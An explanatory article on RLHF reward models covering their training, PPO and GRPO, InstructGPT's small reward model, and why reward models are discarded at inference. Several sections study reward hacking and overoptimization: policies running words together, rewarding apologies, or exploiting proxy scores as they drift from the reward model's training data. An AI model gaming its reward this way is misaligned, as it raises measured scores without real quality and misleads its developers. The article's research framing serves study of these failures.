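# Reward models in RLHF: why they are discarded at inference, and whether they could be kept and trained with the policy

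## How a language model is trained from human preferences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. It suits tasks, such as summarizing a long post, for which nobody can write down a rule for a good result but most people can tell a better result from a worse one. People compare answers, and developers use these comparisons to train a neural network, the reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. They then adjust the language model, called the policy, so that its answers earn higher scores from the reward model. In standard RLHF, the trained policy answers users without the reward model, whose training data may take thousands of hours of paid work to collect.

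Early work applied the method to simulated robots and Atari games. Two OpenAI papers then established the usual procedure for language models, which is supervised fine-tuning, then reward modeling, then reinforcement learning. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) describes models trained to summarize Reddit posts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) extended the method to instructions of all kinds and introduced InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT.

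### Supervised fine-tuning

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A program draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Pretraining on web text makes the model good at continuing web pages, which is different from answering questions. Lambert's 2026 textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (called the RLHF Book online) gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B, a large model that had only been pretrained. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model added the right name, followed by loosely related fragments about governors, treaties and calendar years.

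Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) narrows this gap by imitation. People write good answers to a set of prompts, and training raises the probability the model gives each successive token of those answers. But Stiennon and colleagues point out that the training objective does not distinguish between inventing a fact and choosing a different synonym, and that it pushes the model to copy poor examples along with good ones.

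### Reward modeling

The reward model begins as a copy of the fine-tuned language model. The language model's many layers turn each token into a long list of numbers that summarizes the text up to that point. A last layer, the unembedding layer, converts the list into one score per vocabulary token, and those scores are converted into probabilities for the next token. Ouyang and colleagues removed this last layer and trained the model to return a single number instead. In the summarization work, the replacement layer computed a weighted sum of the list, with weights that were random at the start.

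The resulting network cannot write text, because the layer that produced probabilities for words is gone. It can only score finished text. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024), a public reproduction of the summarization work, reads the score at the special token that marks the end of an answer, because training corrects the output only at that position. The network also outputs numbers at earlier positions, but these are not valid scores. In one example, nearly all of them were negative, as low as −7.04, while the final score was 0.65. An answer without an end token had no defined reward, so the reproduction gave it a fixed −1.

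The training data are comparisons, each with a prompt x, an answer that a labeler preferred and an answer that the labeler rejected. To get from comparisons to scores, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives the probability that a person prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ as

exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))]

where r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x. Dividing top and bottom by exp(r(x, y₁)) reduces this to σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training looks for the scores that make the labelers' actual choices most probable, which amounts to making the following loss small on average:

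loss = −log σ( r(x, y_preferred) − r(x, y_rejected) )

If both answers get the same score, the labeler's choice has a probability of 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred answer scores one point higher, the probability rises to 0.73 and the loss falls to 0.31. If it scores one point lower, the loss rises to 1.31. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change it. Both OpenAI teams therefore shifted the scores so that human-written answers averaged zero.

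The score only roughly approximates human judgment. In the reproduction by Huang and colleagues, reward models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) agreed with labelers on about 63, 67 and 69 percent of held-out comparisons. Some of the shortfall reflects disagreement among people. Researchers on the original summarization project agreed with one another only 73 percent of the time.

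### Reinforcement learning with PPO

The policy, which also begins as the fine-tuned model, now writes answers to a supply of prompts, and the reward model scores them. No human labels enter at this stage. The aim is a policy π that maximizes the following quantity, on average over the prompts and over the answers the policy writes:

r(x, y) − β log[ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ]

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives answer y to prompt x, and π_ref(y | x) is the probability under the reference model, a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning. The average of the logarithm over the policy's answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution is from the reference model's. The whole deduction is called the KL penalty, and β sets its size. If the policy has made an answer ten times as probable as before, the penalty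 subtracts 2.3β from that answer's reward. Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It deters the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the policy's output close to the text on which the reward model was trained.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual algorithm for this search, keeps four networks in memory. The policy writes an answer token by token. The reference model computes the probability of the same tokens, which is used to calculate the KL penalty. The reward model scores the finished answer with a single number. Because that number doesn't show which tokens helped and which hurt, the value model predicts at each token, from the answer so far, the reward still to come after penalties. The token's advantage is the outcome minus this prediction. PPO makes tokens with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage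 less probable. The value model is trained alongside the policy to reduce its prediction errors, while the reward model and the reference model stay fixed.

PPO also limits the size of each change. Let ρ be the ratio of a token's new probability to its probability when the policy wrote the answer, and let A be its advantage. For each token PPO maximizes

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A )

where the clip function holds ρ between the two limits. With ε = 0.2, the setting of Huang and colleagues, a token with a positive advantage gets no further push from that batch of answers once its probability has risen by a fifth.

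This training takes a lot of computation and memory. In the summarization work, the policy, the reward model and the value model were the same size, and reinforcement learning on the 6.7-billion-parameter policy took about 320 GPU-days. For their largest runs, Huang and colleagues had to move the reward model and the reference model out of GPU memory. Sharing weights between the policy and the value model could save memory, but Stiennon and colleagues kept them separate because updates to the value model could partly destroy the policy's pretrained abilities early in training. They initialized the value model from the reward model's weights instead. Any plan to merge the policy and the reward model into one network has to account for that kind of interference.

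PPO needs only a score from the reward model, and the gradient that updates the policy does not pass through the reward model's weights. A person, a program or a different model could supply the score instead. After training, the policy can write answers without the other three networks used in training.

### Where the preferences end up

The objective has an exact ideal solution:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

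The ideal policy π* multiplies each answer's old probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, then divides by Z(x), the sum that makes the new probabilities add up to one. This policy is the best because the average objective for a prompt equals β log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence between π and π*. The first term does not depend on π, and the KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the maximum is at π = π*. Z(x) is infeasible to compute for a real prompt because the sum runs over every possible text, so PPO approaches π* by sampling.

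Suppose that a prompt has only three possible answers and that β = 1.

| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | Reference probability × e^reward | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.38 |
| C | 0.1 | 2 | 0.74 | 0.34 |

Answer C has the highest reward, but B ends up the most probable because the reference model gave C so little probability. The average reward rises from 0.5 to 1.06. A policy that always returned C would have a reward of 2 and a penalty of log 10, or 2.30, so it would score −0.30, compared with 0.77 for the ideal policy. If β is reduced to 0.1, the ideal policy returns C more than 99.9 percent of the time.

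The policy's probabilities now encode the preferences, which can be recovered from them. For the ideal policy, β times the logarithm of an answer's new probability over its old one equals its reward, less a constant that is the same for every answer to that prompt. In the example, log(0.34/0.1) exceeds log(0.38/0.3) by about 1, which is the gap between the rewards of C and B. (Direct preference optimization, a later method, uses this relation to train a policy with no separate reward model.) To the extent that real training approaches the ideal, the policy therefore retains what the reward model contributed. However, the ideal policy in the example still returns the worst answer 28 percent of the time, and a system that kept the reward model could use it to pick the best of several answers.

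### Reward hacking and distribution shift

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without improving the quality it is meant to measure. Huang and colleagues found this in two training runs with one-billion-parameter models. The policies moved unusually far from the reference model and earned a higher reward than the other runs, even after the KL penalty. But GPT-3.5, used as an outside judge, preferred their summaries to human-written ones less than 20 percent of the time. The policies had learned to run words together, as in "Opinionsandadvicewouldbegreatlyappreciated".

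To measure the decline, Stiennon and colleagues trained several policies against one early reward model, varying the strength of the KL penalty, and asked labelers to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, labelers' preference for them fell increasingly short of the reward model's predictions, until higher scores went with worse summaries. Overoptimization is the stage at which measured reward keeps rising while true quality falls.

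Much of the trouble comes from distribution shift, a difference between the data a model is trained on and the data it is used on. The reward model is trained on one policy's answers but must score another's, and every reinforcement learning update moves the policy further from the answers that labelers compared. Accuracy can vary a good deal with the source of the text. In the Reddit data, the training comparisons cover 47 pairings of summary sources, while the validation comparisons cover 241. The smallest reward model of Huang and colleagues had an accuracy between 51 and 77 percent, depending on the validation batch. The batches have little documentation, so the shift in sources may not be the only cause.

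The KL penalty addresses the problem by keeping the policy close to the model it started from. Alternatively, developers can collect comparisons of the current policy's answers and train a new reward model on them. Ouyang and colleagues note that developers can repeat this cycle of reward modeling and reinforcement learning indefinitely, though most of their own comparisons came from policies that had been fine-tuned only with supervised learning.

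### How far current training has moved

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, removes the value model. The policy writes several answers to the same prompt, and the group's average reward takes the place of the value model's prediction:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Every token of answer i gets the same advantage A_i. *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* (2026), a study of math and code training, uses groups of eight answers. If two are correct and earn 1 while the rest earn 0, the correct answers get an advantage of 1.73 and the others −0.58. If all eight earn the same reward, their advantages are all zero. GRPO avoids a reward model only where something other than a learned model supplies the rewards, although *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of reward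 models, describes it as avoiding both the reward model and the value model.

Often a rule-based checker scores the answers instead of a reward model. Calvin University's *Training Pipeline*, a page of course notes, lists the common forms: a program compares the answer to a math problem with the correct one, runs a test suite on code, or confirms that the model called the right tool with the right arguments. A checker has no weights to train and does not lose accuracy merely because the policy has changed. Reward hacking is still possible, for instance when the policy writes code that passes the particular tests but fails otherwise, and a checker cannot judge whether a letter is tactful. Lambert reports that many developers who train models to reason also turn off the KL penalty, which makes the reference model unnecessary. A run with GRPO, a checker and no KL penalty needs only one of PPO's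 four networks, the policy.

Lambert traces the change through published recipes. Tülu 3, an open recipe from late 2024, used about a million examples for supervised fine-tuning and a million preference pairs, then added a small round of reinforcement learning with checkers on about 10,000 prompts. DeepSeek-R1, from January 2025, centered on large-scale reinforcement learning on checkable problems and used reward models for general preferences only in the final round. Reinforcement learning was still a small part of the total compute. The RLHF Book counts 147,000 processor-hours for it, compared with 2.8 million for pretraining the underlying model, and reports that the share has been growing since.

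Several 2026 recipes train separate expert models and then combine them. DeepSeek says it trained experts for different domains of DeepSeek-V4, each with supervised fine-tuning and GRPO, and combined them by on-policy distillation, in which the final model writes answers and training moves its token probabilities toward those of the experts. According to Lambert, DeepSeek-V4 draws on more than ten experts and Kimi K3, another Chinese model, on nine, though developers are far from unanimous about the method. When distillation is the last step, reward models and checkers affect the deployed model only through the experts they help train.

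Learned judges remain in use for work that no program can check, but many are now generative reward models, which are language models that write their verdicts in words, sometimes with a score at the end. Kili Technology, a data-labeling company, reports that DeepSeek-V4's training used one in place of single-number reward models for tasks that are hard to verify. *Kimi K2* (Nain, 2025), a summary of the technical report on Kimi K3's predecessor, describes combining checkable rewards with a rubric that the model uses to critique its own output. Wu attributes the growing popularity of generative reward models to their use of large models' reasoning ability, but Lambert finds that they tend to trail existing reward models on tests of judging accuracy. Unlike the reward models of 2020 and 2022, a generative reward model keeps its unembedding layer, so the same network can write answers as well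 as judge them.

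## InstructGPT: a small reward model used only in training

OpenAI trained InstructGPT in three sizes, with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. A single reward model with 6 billion parameters supplied the reward for all three, and none of the finished models includes it. The developers explained why they kept the reward model small but not why they left it out of the finished models, probably because nobody at the time expected them to include it.

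### One reward model for three policies

About 40 contractors supplied the human data. Ouyang and colleagues used roughly 13,000 prompts for supervised fine-tuning, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for PPO. The reward model was trained on far more comparisons than prompts, because labelers ranked four to nine answers to each prompt and a ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, or up to 36. When the team shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the same answer could appear in up to eight separate updates, and the reward model overfitted within a single pass. Training on all the pairs from a prompt at once prevented this and took less compute, because the network processed each answer only once.

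Ouyang and colleagues used the same 6-billion-parameter reward model for every policy, from one less than a quarter of its size to one 29 times its size. According to their appendix, reward models with 175 billion parameters could reach a lower validation loss, which means they could predict labelers' choices better. But their training was less stable, which made them poor starting points for the value model, and using a reward model and value model of that size would have greatly increased the computation that PPO needed. In preliminary experiments, 6-billion-parameter reward models trained stably at a wide range of learning rates and led to equally strong policies. Using the same reward model throughout also made it easier to see the effect of policy size.

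The stability argument is partly about the value model, so it has less force for developers who now use GRPO.

Small reward and value models saved memory during training. For the largest policy, PPO held the policy and a reference model, with 175 billion parameters each, and a reward model and a value model, with 6 billion each. That is 362 billion parameters in total, compared with 700 billion if all four models had been the policy's size.

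| Policy | Reward model's size relative to the policy | Parameters held during PPO | Parameters with four equal networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 4.6 times | 14.6 billion | 5.2 billion |
| 6 billion | equal | 24 billion | 24 billion |
| 175 billion | 1/29 | 362 billion | 700 billion |

The team stored weights at two bytes per parameter, so using a small reward model and value model cut the weights of the largest run from 1,400 to 724 gigabytes. The team also kept master copies of weights at four bytes per parameter. If only the policy and the value model need these copies, because only they are trained, the small models save just as much memory again. For the smallest policy, the shared reward model nearly tripled the memory, so saving memory can't have been the reason for using it there.

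Saving computation looks like a weaker reason for using a small reward model when only a single run is counted. PPO training of the largest policy took 60 petaflop/s-days (a petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at 10¹⁵ operations per second), compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3, the model it started from. If a larger reward model had doubled the computation for PPO, it would still have been about 3 percent of that for pretraining. But developers repeat such runs many times while they look for good settings.

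The small reward model seems to have predicted labelers' preferences reasonably well. Ouyang and colleagues split their labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the choices of the labelers they were trained on 72.4 percent of the time and those of the remaining group 69.6 percent of the time. Labelers agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time. A reward model could score higher than that, because a model that always predicted the majority's choice would match individual labelers more often than they match each other. A larger reward model might therefore have been somewhat more accurate.

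### Why the finished system leaves it out

Ouyang and colleagues use the reward model to provide the reward for PPO, then evaluate the policy alone. They give no reason for leaving the reward model out, so any explanation must be inferred from how the method works.

The policy can write an answer without the reward model. The reward model can't guide the policy partway through an answer, because its scores are valid only for finished answers. *Why reward models are key for alignment*, an early 2024 post in the Interconnects newsletter, gives an example in which the unfinished "I love to walk the dog, what do you" scored 2.38, while the complete question scored 1.30.

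The policy's weights also already contain the preferences, though not completely. *Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du et al., 2024) compared training a policy against a reward model with using the reward model to pick the best of several sampled answers on math, science and coding benchmarks. Training improved results considerably less than picking did, so the trained policy had not absorbed everything the reward model could contribute.

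Results on medical questions suggest that whether it is better to train on a reward or to select answers with it depends on the policy. *Rewarding Reasoning, Not Answers* (2026) compares the two using the same kind of reward and 16 samples per question. The reward comes from a process reward model, which scores the steps of an argument as well as its conclusion. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, training scored higher on all four datasets, averaging 0.734 against 0.685 for the best selection method. With a 1.7-billion-parameter policy, selection scored higher, 0.633 to 0.614. The paper's explanation is that training helps only if the policy can learn to reason better, while selection needs only an occasional good answer that the reward model can recognize. The size at which training overtakes selection is specific to these models, and a 4-billion-parameter model from 2022 would probably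 do better with selection.

Perhaps the most practical reason to discard the reward model at inference is that scoring a single answer doesn't change what the user gets, unless the system can write another answer, choose among several or withhold a bad one. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a critical review of RLHF, notes that developers can sample several answers and rank them with the reward model, either instead of reinforcement learning or in addition to it. This method, called best-of-n, multiplies the compute needed to write an answer by n.

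Withholding low-scoring answers requires generating only one answer per prompt, but it also requires a score threshold, which a standard reward model is poorly suited to provide. Training compares only answers to the same prompt, so the loss would be the same if every answer to one prompt scored five points higher and every answer to another scored five points lower. Training therefore doesn't guarantee that a score of 0.4 means the same quality for a poem as for a tax question.

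Keeping the 6-billion-parameter reward model would have required little extra memory for the largest policy, adding 3.4 percent to its 175 billion parameters. Scoring an answer would have added a similarly small share of computation. For the 1.3-billion-parameter policy, however, keeping the reward model would have made the deployed system more than five times as large.

Ouyang and colleagues also used their reward model to choose among versions of other models, so "discarded" is a little too strong. They picked their final supervised models by reward score, which predicted human preferences better than validation loss did, and picked the checkpoints of two comparison models the same way. Two of the researchers also each spent an hour looking for text that would make plain GPT-3 follow instructions, and the team chose the text that earned GPT-3 the highest reward score.

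A reward model can also be reused outside the project it was trained for. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, takes all the rewards for its RLHF stage from a public 8-billion-parameter reward model that another team had trained. An Interconnects post argues that reward models should also be probed with constructed pairs of texts to find biases in the preference data. It criticizes the practice of seeing reward models as "intermediate artifacts of the training process" and ignoring what they could reveal.

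### Measuring overoptimization

A smaller reward model should be more prone to overoptimization. Measuring this with people would take a great many labels, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a model instead. It treated the scores of InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, called the "gold" model, as the truth, and used that model to label 100,000 pairs of answers. It then trained "proxy" reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of those pairs, optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, and tracked the gold score along the way.

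The gold score first rose and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the initial one, and let the initial policy's gold score be zero. For reinforcement learning, the following curve fitted the results:

R(d) = d (α − β log d)

For best-of-n the curve was d(α − βd). Gao and colleagues settled on that form after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. In both formulas α stands for the gain from optimization and β for the rate at which the gain erodes. (The reinforcement learning formula probably fails very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.)

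The reinforcement learning curve peaks where its derivative is zero, at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the gold score there is β times that distance. For example, if α = 1 and β = 0.5, the peak is at a KL divergence of 7.4, with a gold score of 1.36. If β is 0.4 instead, the peak is at a KL divergence of 20, with a gold score of 1.79. In either case, the gold score falls back to zero when d reaches about 2.7 times its value at the peak.

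In reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same for proxy reward models of every size, while β fell smoothly, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the parameter count. A larger reward model therefore allowed more optimization before the policy's quality began to drop, and that quality reached a higher peak.

More preference data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the 2022 study found no explicit law for the amount of data, and Gao and colleagues describe the trend for data as less clean than the trend for model size.

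The result most relevant to InstructGPT is that a larger policy did not exploit the flaws of a small reward model much sooner than a smaller policy did. Gao and colleagues optimized policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against a reward model with 12 million, so the policies were 100 and 500 times larger than the reward model. The larger policy, which started from a higher gold score, gained less, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same. Results were similar with a 3-billion-parameter reward model. Two policy sizes are weak evidence for a general rule, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge.

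InstructGPT relied on a KL penalty to limit overoptimization. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty stopped the policy earlier on the same curve but didn't improve the gold score at any given distance from the initial policy. They warn that this finding may be sensitive to the algorithm's settings.

Gao and colleagues attribute the decline in gold score mainly to distribution shift. A reward model might learn from ordinary answers that longer is better, for example, and keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Independent noise in the proxy score would not produce such a decline. Suppose that the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and that the gold score and the noise follow bell curves of equal width. If a policy selects answers whose proxy score is two points above average, their gold score will be one point above average, on average, because noise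 accounts for the other point. Selecting for a higher proxy score would therefore keep raising the gold score, at half the rate.

The experiment's gold judge is itself a reward model with the same architecture as the proxies, so the experiment leaves out every way in which labels can misrepresent what people want. Researchers still use this design. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) pairs policies of 1 to 3 billion parameters with proxies of equal size and a stronger gold model. Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the same formula fits methods that train the policy directly on preferences, with GPT-4's judgments as the measure of quality.

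### Does a larger reward model train a better policy?

Results are less uniform in experiments closer to real training. Hou and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter policy with PPO against reward models of 9 and 32 billion parameters. With four sampled answers per prompt, the policy's average on five reasoning and knowledge benchmarks rose from 50.7 to 52.3 with the smaller reward model and to 53.5 with the larger one. With 16 answers per prompt, the averages were 53.0 and 53.6, so the larger reward model's advantage shrank from 1.2 points to 0.6.

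On AlignBench, a test of general answer quality, the smaller reward model did clearly better. Hou and colleagues suspect that the larger one fitted noise in the preference data. InstructGPT's task was more like AlignBench than a math test, so this result somewhat supports the claim that a small reward model was enough.

The same study also varied the size of the policy. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average gain on reasoning tasks fell from 4.4 percent for a 9-billion-parameter policy to 1.9 percent for a 200-billion-parameter one. Gains also shrank for larger policies when the reward model had 200 billion parameters, so much of the drop may be due to stronger policies having less left to learn from this kind of training, rather than to the reward model being too small.

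*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on NVIDIA's reasoning models, strongly favors large reward models. In the RLHF stage, the developers used a 72-billion-parameter reward model to train policies of 8 and 14 billion parameters. In a separate comparison, they trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with reward models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. These reward models differed little in accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test, scoring from 92.0 to 95.2 percent. Yet the policy trained with the largest one gave the best answers on a chat benchmark once the scoring corrected for style, while smaller ones noticeably lowered the policy's chat, math and coding scores. The smaller models' rewards depended more on style than on overall quality. Their rewards were also noisier, so training needed a KL penalty and other adjustments to stay stable, which were unnecessary with the 72-billion-parameter model.

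*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) is the most systematic study of the relative size of reward model and policy. It paired reward models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters with policies of 0.6 to 8 billion on creative writing. The policy wrote two stories for each prompt, the reward model chose one, and training made the chosen story more probable relative to the other. A 32-billion-parameter gold model, trained on Reddit votes, then gave the policies Elo ratings, as used in chess.

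A 4-billion-parameter policy reached a rating of 1467 when trained with a 4-billion-parameter judge, 1513 with an 8-billion-parameter judge and 1630 with a 14-billion-parameter judge. These judges gave verdicts without written reasoning, and each rating is the average of a run's five best checkpoints. Ratings thus kept rising up to a judge 3.5 times the policy's size. In a fit across the runs with such judges, doubling the judge's size was associated with 136 more points and doubling the policy's size with 176 more.

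Size was not the only property of a judge that affected the policy, and accuracy was a poor guide to how good the policy would be. Judges that reasoned before their verdict agreed with the gold model more often on a fixed set of stories than judges that didn't, but they produced the worse policy in seven of eight matched comparisons. The team also trained the two kinds of judge differently, so the reasoning itself may not be the cause. Among successive versions of one reasoning judge, a version with 79.2 percent accuracy trained a better policy than a later one with 82.3 percent. These results weaken the case that a reward model with a lower validation loss will train a better policy, which was the main argument for the 175-billion-parameter reward model that OpenAI chose not to use.

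Raychev and colleagues also report a result that is in tension with the 2022 finding that larger policies don't exploit a judge sooner. Under a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the 8-billion-parameter policy reached its best gold rating at about step 130 and the 4-billion one at about step 320, while the smaller policies were still near their best at the end, around step 460. The two studies use different algorithms, and this one measures training steps while the earlier one measures KL divergence. Still, the result is a reason not to rely too heavily on the 2022 finding, which is based on two policy sizes.

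The gold ratings should be treated with some caution. In one setting, 94 percent of the stories from a highly rated policy began with the same line. When Raychev and colleagues asked a different, larger model to compare 80 pairs of stories, the apparent winners under the gold model won only 42. This check compared two kinds of judge and did not test the effect of their size, but it shows that a learned standard of quality can be far from settled.

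A good training method can also make up for a reward model's smaller size. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) gives reward models of 1.8 and 7 billion parameters an extra round of pretraining for judging. When used to train an 8-billion-parameter policy with RLHF, these models often outperformed conventional reward models of 20 to 72 billion parameters.

Developers have mostly moved toward larger judges. Meta's Llama 2 used reward models as large as its policy, and one 2026 system uses verifiers of 20 and 120 billion parameters to grade a 7-billion-parameter policy. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses a generative reward model with 235 billion parameters. OpenAI's small reward model looks like a reasonable way to save compute with a 175-billion-parameter policy in 2022, when training a larger reward model was unstable and labels were few. The later evidence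 doesn't support a general rule that judging needs a much smaller network than writing.

### Can the score still judge the trained policy?

If a developer kept the reward model at inference, it would be scoring answers from a policy trained to get high scores from it. That is a good reason to trust those scores less than the ones it gives to other answers.

In a 2022 experiment that Lambert describes, Bai and colleagues split a preference dataset in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimized a policy against one of the two. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains in that model's score no longer raised the other's, even though both models had learned from the same kind of data. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. An overoptimized policy earns more reward on new prompts as well as old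 ones, but the higher reward no longer reflects progress toward the goal.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) describes an earlier experiment with Atari games, in which researchers froze a fully trained reward model and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The agent's score from the reward model rose while its actual game score plummeted. For language models, *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to apologies. The policy began apologizing, and training collapsed. The same reward model would not have caught the problem at inference, because it would have given the apologies high scores there too.

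To choose among sampled answers, a reward model must correctly rank two answers from the same trained policy. *D2PO* (2024) measures this ability against a known gold reward. In most of its settings, a fixed reward model's accuracy on pairs from the current policy declined as training went on, and at some points it was about 50 percent, which is chance level. Some of the decline may occur because a policy's answers tend to become more alike as it improves, and similar answers are harder to rank.

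*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains the problem statistically. A reward model fitted to answers from the supervised policy is an inconsistent estimate of the reward model that would suit the current policy, which means it would stay wrong however many comparisons of the old answers were added.

A reward model kept after light optimization can still be informative, though it may not be after heavy optimization. The curves of Gao and colleagues have a long rising stretch, on which a higher proxy score still means a better answer on average. But *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (2023) finds that accuracy falls on unfamiliar prompts and falls further on unfamiliar answers. It also finds that the reward model's confidence matches its accuracy well on answers very unlike the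 training data, but is too high on answers only somewhat unlike it. A policy held near its starting point by a KL penalty probably produces many of these somewhat unfamiliar answers, on which the reward model is wrong more often than its scores suggest.

The obvious remedy is to collect new comparisons of the current policy's answers, and Gao and colleagues estimate how much this would help. Suppose that a developer covers the distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, that α and β stay the same, and that the distances add up. Each round then contributes (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and the total exceeds that of a single round by βd log k. The benefit is largest when erosion is fast and the policy has far to go, which is also when a fixed reward model does worst. The formula must break down for very short rounds, but Gao and colleagues do not establish at what length this happens.

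## Retraining the reward model as the policy changes: from Atari to Llama 2

Early RLHF trained the reward model and the policy together. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) applied the method to Atari games and simulated robots, and people kept comparing clips of an agent's behavior while it learned. Later, teams working on language models froze the reward model during each training run and retrained it between runs, mostly for practical reasons.

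### Labels throughout training

Christiano and colleagues ran three processes at the same time. In the first, the policy played the game and learned to maximize the reward that the reward model predicted. The second picked pairs of one- to two-second clips from that play and sent them to a person to compare. The third fitted the reward model to the person's choices and passed the new weights back to the first. The reward model scored each moment of play, and a clip's score in the Bradley–Terry formula was the sum of those scores over the clip.

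A changing reward is a problem for a policy that has already settled into one way of acting. The team therefore chose training algorithms from the same family as PPO, which had previously worked well with changing rewards, and gave the simulated robots a bonus for varied actions so they would keep exploring.

In the Atari experiments, people gave feedback fastest at the start. The first 500 comparisons covered an untrained policy's play. After that, the labeling rate fell roughly in proportion to 5/(T + 5), where T is the number of frames played, in millions. It had halved after 5 million frames and was about an eleventh of its starting value by the end of a 50-million-frame run. The reward model trained only on the latest 3,000 labels, out of 5,500 in total, which gave new kinds of play enough weight.

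The team tested whether the later labels mattered by collecting all the labels at the beginning instead. A program that knew the game's true score did the labeling, so human mistakes could not affect the result. The agents did poorly because their reward model had captured only part of the true reward, and maximizing that part could produce bizarre behavior. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so volleys became extremely long. Christiano and colleagues concluded that human feedback "needs to be intertwined with RL learning rather than provided statically".

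That conclusion probably applies less strongly to language models. An untrained Atari agent acts at random, so the early clips contained almost no competent play for the reward model to learn from. A fine-tuned language model already writes sensible answers before reinforcement learning starts, so comparisons of those answers give the reward model more information about what a good answer looks like.

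New labels were also cheap in this setting. The average comparison took a person three to five seconds, and 5,000 labels cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for a day of computing. Comparing several summaries of a long post takes much longer.

### Online and offline training of a language model

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues applied continuous labeling to the 774-million-parameter GPT-2. They trained it on four tasks: continuing a passage cheerfully, continuing a passage with vivid description, summarizing news articles, and summarizing Reddit posts. For each prompt, labelers picked the best of four answers.

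In the online version of the experiment, labelers judged the current policy's answers throughout a PPO run of 2 million answers. Before the policy could write answer number n, the system had to have collected this many labels:

l(n) = N₀ + (N − N₀) · (1 − (1 − n/2,000,000)²)

N₀ is the number of labels collected before PPO began, and N is the total. By the halfway point of the run, labelers had to have provided three quarters of the remaining N − N₀ labels. If they fell behind schedule, training paused.

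The team trained the reward model before PPO began and retrained it 19 times during the run, with the same number of new labels between retrainings. Since labels came in fastest at the start, about half of the retraining took place in the first 30 percent of the run. Each time, the team discarded the old reward model and trained a new one from the original language model, with a single pass through all the labels collected so far. The reward model and the policy were separate networks because attempts to use one network for both had failed.

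In the offline version, labelers saw only the original model's answers, and the reward model stayed fixed. On the style tasks, with 5,000 labels, the two versions did about equally well. Labelers split evenly on cheerfulness and favored the online policy by 52 to 48 on description. On summarization, with 60,000 labels, they preferred the online policy by 64 to 36 on Reddit posts and by 65 to 35 on news. (The paper's introduction gives 71 percent for Reddit posts, but the table of results gives 64.)

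Online training also had a three-point advantage on ROUGE, which measures the overlap between a summary and a human-written one. Ziegler and colleagues warn that this gap may be largely noise, because training runs vary considerably and are expensive to repeat with human labelers.

The same caution applies to the labelers' preferences, because another pair of runs might have come out differently. With 1,024 articles per comparison, the sampling error on a 64 percent win rate is only about 1.5 points, so labelers clearly preferred this online policy to this offline one. But on Reddit posts, a policy trained with 60,000 labels won only 40 percent of comparisons against one trained with half as many, which is hard to explain except by differences between runs. The online advantage appeared on both summarization tasks, so it is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

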